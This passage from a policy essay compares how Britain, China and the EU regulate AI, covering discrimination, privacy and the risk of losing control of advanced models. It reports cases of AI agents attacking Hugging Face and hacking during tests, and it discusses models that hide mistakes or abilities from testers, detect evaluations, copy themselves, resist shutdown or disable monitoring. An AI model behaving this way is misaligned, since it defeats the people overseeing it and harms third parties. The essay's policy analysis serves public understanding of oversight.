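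An imaginary case illustrates several of them. A company in London trains a frontier model, and its own tests suggest that the model hides its mistakes from its supervisors. The company does not have to let the institute examine the model or have its safety claims independently verified. If the model escapes from a test environment, the developer has no general duty to report it. An employee who tells a newspaper has too little protection. No minister has a specific power to stop the company from publishing the model's weights for anyone to download, even though publication could never be reversed.

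The committee thinks Britain may need five approaches together rather than a single frontier law: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Of these, a digital right to a remedy would matter most to the families waiting for their rent. The duty to prevent harm could cover both those families and the risk of losing control of a model, depending on how Parliament defined harm. The committee lists that definition as the first of its ten gaps.

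The prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July, spoke to another committee of MPs on 30 November. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), had warned him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors were highly uncertain about this. Companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and AI improving itself without human involvement had become a much closer prospect in recent months. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors' view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

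This is much stronger than the sentence in the 2021 strategy. It comes from officials who test frontier models, and it concerns developments they think they can already see. It is still a judgement rather than a measurement, and an institute that works on these risks has some incentive to stress them.

Burnham's answer is mainly diplomatic. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: AI that does what people want and that they can interrupt, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The first aim combines intent alignment with an off switch. None of the four mentions discrimination or privacy by name, though both could arguably fall under public benefit.

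At home, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget set aside another £500m for purposes including testing frontier AI and protecting schools, hospitals and councils from cyberattack. His office did not say how much of that, if any, would go to alignment research. He was also dealing with a present harm from a cyberattack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Insecure systems can hurt people who depend on benefits, as unfair ones can. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, though investigators had not finished their work.

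Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders to meet in November 2027. His office promised to pass the cyber security bill before then, with a further amendment requiring a review of whether its rules should cover the government's own services.

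## China: human control, political values and loss-of-control risk

China's central government has written more binding rules for AI companies than the American or British governments have. Its officials pursue two kinds of alignment. They require chatbots and similar products to produce content that fits political values chosen by the Communist Party, and they want people to remain able to direct AI systems and stop them. Companies face penalties for breaking the content rules, but most official documents on human control are only guidance.

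### How a chatbot passes the test on socialist values

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The measures took effect that August and require providers to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's list of twelve values that includes patriotism, equality and the rule of law. The prohibitions that follow matter more to developers than the list does. For example, a service may not produce calls to overthrow the socialist system, or material that harms national unity or the country's image.

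The same article requires providers to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, sex, age and health, and to respect privacy. This makes political loyalty and fairness part of one legal duty, though officials do not seem to give them equal weight. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) concludes that the safety evaluations under the measures are mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive content.

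The measures do not explain how a company can prove that its chatbot upholds socialist values. A standards body known as TC260 supplied the details in February 2024, in guidance that lists 31 risks. Eight of them concern socialist values and nine concern discrimination. A provider has to check its training data, its model's answers and its model's refusals:

- *Training data*: staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
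- *Answers*: the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks. Staff check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and 90 per cent must be acceptable.
- *Refusals*: out of 300 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 285. Out of 300 that it should answer, on subjects that include China's history and political system, it may refuse no more than 15.

The limit on wrongful refusals stops a developer from passing by making its chatbot avoid the subject of China altogether. A model could still pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. A national standard took over most of these requirements in November 2025.

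A company whose service could influence public opinion must submit a security assessment and register with the regulator. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 generative AI services.

This is value alignment in Gabriel's sense, with the Party choosing the values. The American order against "woke AI" also lets a government choose values, but it applies only to models that federal agencies buy, whereas the Chinese measures cover any service offered to the public in mainland China. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 killing of protesters in Beijing would satisfy the Chinese regulator. But Gabriel and Ghazavi want principles that the people affected could widely endorse, and the chatbot would not meet that standard because those people are not free to object.

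The 2023 measures do not apply to systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. This exemption makes sense for a rule about public opinion, but it leaves a large gap in protection against loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a Chinese company running a similar test would not have had to register anything under the measures. TC260's guidance advised providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no test or pass mark for any of these behaviours.

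### Human control in plans, norms and frameworks

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan called for officials to watch AI's effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, and to keep its development safe and controllable. It also set a target for China to have the beginnings of a system of AI laws and an ability to assess and control AI's risks by 2025. It did not describe an AI system escaping human direction. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" can also mean that foreign suppliers are unable to cut the technology off, so the word alone is poor evidence of concern about AGI. The plan gave instructions to ministries and placed no duty on companies.

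The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* of September 2021 are clearer. An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology wrote that people should be free to refuse an AI service, stop interacting with an AI system at any time, and shut it down. The aim was to "ensure that AI is always under human control", in the translation that Singer and colleagues quote. Russell and Bostrom had discussed the off switch as a technical problem, and the committee made using it an entitlement. But the norms carry no penalties, and the committee did not say how to keep a capable system from resisting shutdown.

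TC260 went further in September 2024, when it published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. Most of it deals with familiar problems such as biased data, leaks of personal information and cyberattacks. In a short passage on the future, the committee warns that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument describes similar behavior, though it doesn't depend on AI being self-aware.

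The second version, published in September 2025, makes preventing loss of control a governing principle and refers to risks that could threaten human survival. It recommends that people keep the final decision at critical points in a system's operation. Both versions are voluntary, although TC260's guidance can become a standard that regulators use, as happened with the tests for chatbots.

In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee published its recommendations for the current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. They call for the use of AI throughout the economy and for better laws, rules of use and ethical guidelines. They also include AI among the fields in which China should strengthen its national security, but don't specifically address AI escaping human control. Five-year plans direct the work of ministries and local governments, and a company can't be fined for failing to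 follow one.

Two binding texts come closer to the subject. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving AI ethics rules and strengthening risk monitoring, but it sets no specific requirements for developers. Rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require a second review by outside experts before anyone develops highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that endanger safety or health. This duty is connected with control, but it applies only to particular uses, and a general-purpose model trained to write software might not fall under it.

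Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang gave the best-known statement of the official position at Davos in January 2025, when he compared safety to a car's brakes and said that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Jack Clark used a similar comparison the following year to criticise American policy. Ding presented safety as what allows a country to go fast, so he did not have to choose between safety and growth. His comparison is less helpful when safety and growth conflict, for instance when a safety test would delay a model that a foreign competitor is about to match.

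### The scholars who persuaded officials

Chinese scientists began discussing catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s, according to Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Singer's team credits a small group with bringing the subject to officials' attention. Several of its members work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose academics often advise the government.

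Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi Jinping has written him a public letter of praise. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing. Xue Lan, a technology policy specialist who advises the State Council, chaired the committee that produced the 2021 norms. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, had led work on principles for safe and controllable AI by 2019. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned the United Nations Security Council about the risk of human extinction from AI, and his institute in Beijing publishes an index of countries' AI safety.

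Events abroad helped the Chinese group. In May 2023 leading Chinese academics signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes, which gave the group a model to copy. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee set the goal of creating an AI safety supervision system. It did not specify the risks, though the official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and international relations. Organisations in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become China's safety institute.

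The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the group launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. It mainly represents China in discussions with foreign institutes. Some members test models, in a few cases to see whether they would help someone with dangerous chemicals, but the association itself does not. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had started with £50m a year and more than 100 employees. Its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

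Singer and colleagues accept that the experts are worried about catastrophe, but they are more cautious about saying the same of the leadership. They describe its immediate priority as promoting innovation to stimulate economic growth, and they think the Party backed the association largely because it wanted a part in international discussions. One sign of that priority came before the association existed, when the final text of the 2023 measures replaced a stricter draft and gave development and safety equal emphasis. Another is that the State Council's legislative programme listed a draft AI law in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025. The success of DeepSeek, whose R1 model impressed foreign competitors in January 2025, gave officials even more reason to let companies move quickly.

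The association's supporters have had some success with voluntary commitments in China. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that an industry alliance drew up under the industry ministry's guidance. These resemble the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, under which developers set risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures. Nobody can penalise a company under either set of commitments for setting its thresholds too high.

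Singer and colleagues suggested watching the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 to see whether China's leaders would make concrete commitments. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI, but he did not announce compulsory safety tests for Chinese frontier models.

### Privacy, labels and artificial companions

Chinese law on near-term harms is much more developed than anything the government has written about loss of control. Besides the 2023 measures, four sets of rules matter most:

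| Rules | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law | November 2021 | Have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data; keep automated decisions fair and explain those that seriously affect somebody |
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register influential algorithms; let users switch off personal recommendations |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Mark AI-generated content visibly and in the data attached to the file |
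| Rules on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Make clear that the user is dealing with a machine; protect users from emotional dependence |

Chinese regulators enforce their data and AI rules. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8bn yuan, then worth $1.2bn, for breaking data laws, including the one on personal information. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products. The newest rules cover services that imitate a human personality. They led ByteDance and Alibaba to plan to remove custom human-like agents before the rules took effect on 15 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported. A December 2025 draft had proposed reminders after two hours of continuous use and a human response when a user threatened suicide.

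The personal information law may offer little help to the families in the housing benefit example. It applies to government bodies as well as companies, and it lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them and refuse a decision made by a machine alone. But the benefits system only ranks applications, and inspectors then decide what to do, so officials could argue that the machine had decided nothing. A family would also have to bring its complaint against the state in a country where courts answer to the Party. Chinese privacy law limits companies' use of personal data far more than it limits police surveillance.

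China's binding rules therefore cover near-term harms and political content, which the government regards as the most urgent harm. A Chinese company can be punished for an unlabelled AI-generated video or a chatbot that criticises the Party, but no rule specifically requires it to stop training its most capable model if that model begins to resist correction in the laboratory.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

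Governments that worry about loss of control have a reason to talk to each other, because an AI agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in another. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration in September 2026. A Commerce Ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) said it took place within a round of trade talks. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

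The American and Chinese governments' accounts differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet again by November, while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", to meet again in November (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry did not confirm this. It said it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, but kept using the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

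The difference in names could cause trouble later, since a channel for "super intelligence incidents" sounds limited to machines above human level, but under the American definition it covers all AI. Neither government has published a list of the events it would report.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that China and the United States use their November meeting to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. These are sensible questions, and the last is the hardest because neither government could easily punish the other for concealing an incident.

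Each government would also have to learn of an incident before it could warn the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents at home. China has had rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, with a deadline of one hour in some cases, but they deal with damage to networks and data, which a model that hid its abilities from its testers might not cause. The United States also had no general federal requirement for AI companies to report incidents, so the channel would at first depend on what companies chose to disclose or what their victims noticed.

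In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The 2021 norms contain almost the same phrase.

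The next day Bessent said, more specifically, that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no military limits. Bessent did not explain whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question the Czech report also raises. In 2024 Xi and Biden had made a narrower and clearer agreement that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

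It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave its date as 27 November and named Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as heads of the delegations. Neither government appears to have announced afterwards that the meeting took place or was cancelled. They may have met privately or let the date pass without meeting.

Bessent and He also lead the trade negotiations, so disputes over trade could disrupt the AI dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The trade truce was due to expire in January 2027. If it failed, a dispute over tariffs could cost the two countries their channel for communicating about AI accidents, when mistrust would make that channel more useful.

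### Concern or diplomacy?

Some observers think Chinese leaders are sincerely worried about losing control of AI. The best evidence is what officials and their advisers have told Chinese audiences. Yao gave his warning about elimination in Shanghai. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making group, held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Party also has a selfish reason to worry, since it has spent decades making sure that nothing in China can act outside its control. Singer and colleagues suggest that Chinese leaders may fear an accident in a Chinese laboratory more than one abroad, because they already keep most foreign AI products away from the Chinese public.

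Others see the statements mainly as diplomacy. Calls for global cooperation require little of China, and they present it as the responsible power while the American president rejects guardrails. China also prefers to have AI governed through the United Nations, where it has more influence than in Western-led groups. CnAISDA, with its English website and lack of domestic functions, fits this reading well. So does China's practice of releasing powerful models with weights that anyone can download. Fu Ying defended open models in an article about the association's launch, arguing that outsiders can find their faults more easily. That may be true of ordinary faults, but a developer cannot recall published weights if a dangerous fault turns up.

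The absence of binding duties does not by itself prove that China's warnings are insincere. British officials have warned their prime minister that control may fail, and Parliament has not yet passed a law requiring developers to prevent this. But China's government can act faster than Britain's when it considers a danger urgent. It issued its measures on generative AI less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared. It has published warnings since September 2024 about AI taking control from humans, but has written no comparable rule on that risk. Chinese leaders probably regard loss of control as a real possibility, but so far they have treated it as less pressing than growth or political stability.

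A change in the pre-release tests would be better evidence than another speech. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese business publication Caixin, argues that the Chinese and US governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. China's regulator already requires assessments before public release, so it could add deception and self-copying to the list of 31 risks without a new institution. It would need a different kind of test, because a model's answers to 2,000 questions are weak evidence of how an agent behaves during a task, as is GPT-4o's refusal to spread tumours.

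## European Union: one law for discrimination, privacy and loss of control

The European Union (EU) deals with unfair decisions, invasions of privacy and loss of control in a single law, the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others, and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk that people will lose control of them. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine developers that neglect this duty, but it has postponed the Act's main rules on discrimination until December 2027. The delay seems to have had causes other than the preference for distant dangers that critics of AGI policy complain about, although it looks like an example of that preference.

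### How a law about uses came to cover models

In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because tax officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The officials had used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, a cruder version of the housing benefit program. Three months later the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules, while regulators elsewhere mostly relied on ethics guidelines and recommendations.

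The Commission wanted to regulate AI by how people used it, so that a program choosing between job applicants would face many duties and one recommending films almost none. Article 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) still lists protecting health, safety and fundamental rights among the law's purposes. Those rights come from the EU's Charter and include privacy, data protection and freedom from discrimination.

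This scheme suited programs built for one job, but one customer may use a large language model to write advertisements and another may use it to screen job applicants. Under the original proposal, a small firm that used the model for screening would have been responsible for biases in a model it could not inspect, while the model's developer would have had few duties. National governments proposed rules for general-purpose AI in 2022. After ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament asked for stricter ones.

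In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected that binding duties on the models themselves could hold back European developers, and proposed codes of conduct instead. In a compromise that December, negotiators agreed to require all developers of general-purpose models to document their work, and only the developers of the most capable models to deal with large-scale risks.

Negotiators gave two main reasons for the new rules. The first was that other companies build products on these models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that a single model can form the basis of many systems, so the firms that build those systems need to understand it to meet their own duties. The second reason was that the strongest models might be dangerous however they were used. The first reason has as much to do with discrimination as with AGI, so the rules on models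 are not only a concession to people worried about AGI.

### Banned uses, risky uses and biased data

The Act's first bans have applied since February 2025. Among other things, nobody may:

- score people on their social behaviour and treat them badly as a result, where the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate;
- predict that somebody will commit a crime purely from a profile of their personality;
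- build a facial recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- use AI to infer the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons.

The next category is "high-risk" AI, which is legal but subject to conditions. It includes systems for recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and public benefits. The housing ministry's program would probably qualify even if it only sorts files for human inspectors, because systems that profile people cannot be exempted on that ground.

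The developer of a high-risk system must examine its training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The European Commission's online text of *Article 10* also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. In the benefits office's case, the ministry's records measured proven fraud, which depended on where the inspectors had been. Developers must look especially hard for bias when a system's results feed back into its later data, as they would if the program kept sending inspectors to the same districts.

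A developer that checks honestly should therefore find the problem. But the Act does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable, or how many cases a developer should check. Chinese regulators gave chatbot companies exact pass marks for their tests, while the EU left such details to technical standards, which were not ready in time.

A developer may also need to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether the program treats them fairly. Van Bekkum (2024) examines a provision that lets developers of high-risk systems collect sensitive data for such checks. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. The legislators' example was a risk-scoring tool for applications for public permits. The data must be strictly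 necessary, and safeguards apply, but the EU has accepted some loss of privacy for the sake of fairness, a trade-off that British ministers were considering in 2021.

Before using a high-risk system, public bodies will also have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The Commission has drafted a template for these assessments and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

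The families waiting for their rent already have some protection. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The families could argue that the inspectors rely on the ranking in the same way.

### What the Act requires of the most capable models

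The Act has no category for AGI. Its rules for advanced AI cover general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", a term that the Act defines and that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces. A risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning abilities at the level of the most advanced ones.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
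3. It can spread widely through the products that people build on the model.

Loss of control over a very capable agent fits this definition easily. Discrimination is harder to classify. A biased model used in thousands of employers' recruitment software would meet the second and third conditions. But a weak model can be as biased as a strong one, so a company could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities.

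In the European Commission's online text of the law, *Recital 110* of the preamble lists harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy alongside "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The wording on control describes intent alignment and matches that of the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU signed about a month before negotiators reached their deal on the law.

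A preamble helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. The binding articles also cover the subject, and ActiveMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out the main duties. Developers must evaluate their models by up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using a model, and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also protect the model against theft and attack.

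The Act presumes that a model needs this treatment if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The threshold is easy to check, since developers know how much computing power they have used, but computing power is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. A company that found a training method twice as efficient could use 8 × 10^24 operations to build a model that would once have needed 1.6 × 10^25, and the presumption would no longer apply.

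The law's drafters expected this. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve, and for tests of capability alongside it. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In 2024 the Commission thought only a handful of companies made systemic-risk models.

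### What the Code of Practice asks about loss of control

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk but gives little detail on how. The Commission appointed independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the writing of a Code of Practice that would provide it, and they finished the Code in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the duties for the most advanced models, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led work on the chapter.

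According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code lists possible causes of loss of control, including deception, self-copying, resistance to goal changes, and power-seeking. Bostrom and Russell had predicted several of these.

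Suppose a company in Paris is preparing to release a model that writes software. For loss of control it would have to do roughly the following:

1. *Set limits in advance.* The company writes a framework that defines measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what the model can do, and states which levels it will accept. At least one level must lie beyond what the model has reached. It might be, for example, the ability to switch off monitoring software without being noticed.
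2. *Work out how control could fail.* It describes the routes by which this model might escape human direction. An agent with access to the company's servers offers more of them than a chatbot does.
3. *Test the model.* The tests should bring out the model's full abilities and allow for the possibility that it will hide them. In most cases outside evaluators must take part as well.
4. *Compare the results with the limits.* The company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and leaves a safety margin for what it does not know.
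5. *Reduce the risk and test again.* It might monitor the agent's actions, restrict who can use it or train it differently. It must also guard the model's weights, including against the model itself. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company should not release the model.
6. *Report to the regulator.* The company sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a report on the risks and its precautions before the model goes on sale. It also assigns responsibility to senior managers.
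7. *Keep watching.* It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. The law firm BCLP gives the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

This is much more specific than anything in the White House Accord or China's voluntary frameworks. It also addresses a problem identified in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The main gap is that the company chooses its own limits in the first step. A developer that expects its next model to be good at disabling monitors could set a higher limit. The AI Office can ask it to justify the choice, but nobody has established what chance of losing control is acceptable.

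### How the Code ranks fundamental rights

The company in Paris must also look for other systemic risks, including those to privacy and from discrimination. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, with particular attention to the four named risks, which include loss of control. The company can therefore examine its model, conclude that it poses no systemic risk of discrimination, and take that assessment no further, but it has to assess loss of control every time.

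The ranking also affects later steps. A company must define measurable limits for the four named risks, but it may use other criteria for other risks if measurable limits are unsuitable. It has 15 days to report a serious infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, compared with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Early drafts of the Code gave more weight to fundamental rights. In late 2024 the drafters included large-scale discrimination among the main risks, but in March 2025 they moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected that this made protection against such harms optional. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the Code neglected the public's access to reliable information.

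The drafters responded partly by requiring every signatory to the final Code to look for risks to fundamental rights, but they did not restore discrimination to the list of risks that companies must always assess. Their general position follows from the law, which limits systemic risk to dangers specific to high-impact capabilities. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also applies only to models, not to the AI systems that people build with them.

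This division of labour is partly justified. The unfairness in the benefits office came from the ministry's own records, and no test of a general-purpose model would have revealed it. But some biases begin in the model. A bias like the one Britain's institute tested for in careers advice could affect every recruitment firm that bought the model. Leaving discrimination to the rules on high-risk uses also makes sense only if those rules are in force, and a year after the experts finished the Code, the EU postponed them.

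Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that do not sign must show the AI Office in some other way that they comply with the Act.

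### Why the rules on discrimination came later

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It delayed those duties by 16 months but did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Maximum fine |
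|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 | €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | €15m or 3% |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | €15m or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | €15m or 3% |

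Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. A company with a turnover of €30bn could be fined up to €2.1bn for a banned practice. The maximum would be €900m for either a biased recruitment system or a failure to assess loss of control, so the penalty for neglecting this future risk is no heavier than the penalty for bias.

The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, a company that made recruitment software would have had to guess what counted as sufficiently representative training data, and in some countries it would have had no regulator to ask. Developers of general-purpose models had neither problem, because they could follow the Code, which was finished, and they answered to a single office in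 Brussels.

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to start work in May 2023, before negotiators had agreed on rules for general-purpose models, so the dates do not suggest that the standards were late because the EU cared less about them. Standards take longer to write than a code that a few experts draft for a handful of companies, because they cover products as different as exam software and medical scanners, and the committees writing them try to reach consensus.

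Industry pressure also played a part. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models. The Trump administration disliked the general-purpose rules at least as much as the high-risk duties. If lobbying alone had decided the matter, the EU would probably have delayed both. One likely explanation for delaying only the high-risk duties is that they affect thousands of European businesses, many of them small, while the duties on advanced models fall mostly on a few large American companies. The legislators repeatedly mention the burden on smaller firms in the Omnibus.

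The EU also sped up some protections against present harms. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI and companies to label deepfakes took effect in August. The speed of these measures suggests that the EU was not concerned mainly with AGI.

So the delay is weak evidence of a preference for future risks. It still leaves people with less protection than the Act was meant to provide, and the gap can last longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start may stay there without meeting them as long as its design does not change significantly. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. A ministry that bought its fraud program in 2027 could therefore use it for several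 years before anybody had to examine the data for bias. Developers of general-purpose models have a shorter grace period. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, a power that neither the American nor the British government has over frontier models in general. But developers do not need permission to release a model, so the Commission would normally use this power after the model's release.

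The powers came into force within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

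Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In the other, the Commission asked companies that had not published summaries of their training data how they complied with copyright law. Neither set seems to have been mainly about discrimination.

In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She suggested that some warnings about human extinction might be marketing, but added that a company that called its own system very dangerous should not sell it. She thought the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity and expected more serious ones later, such as help with biological weapons. Uuk reports that the Commission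 then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

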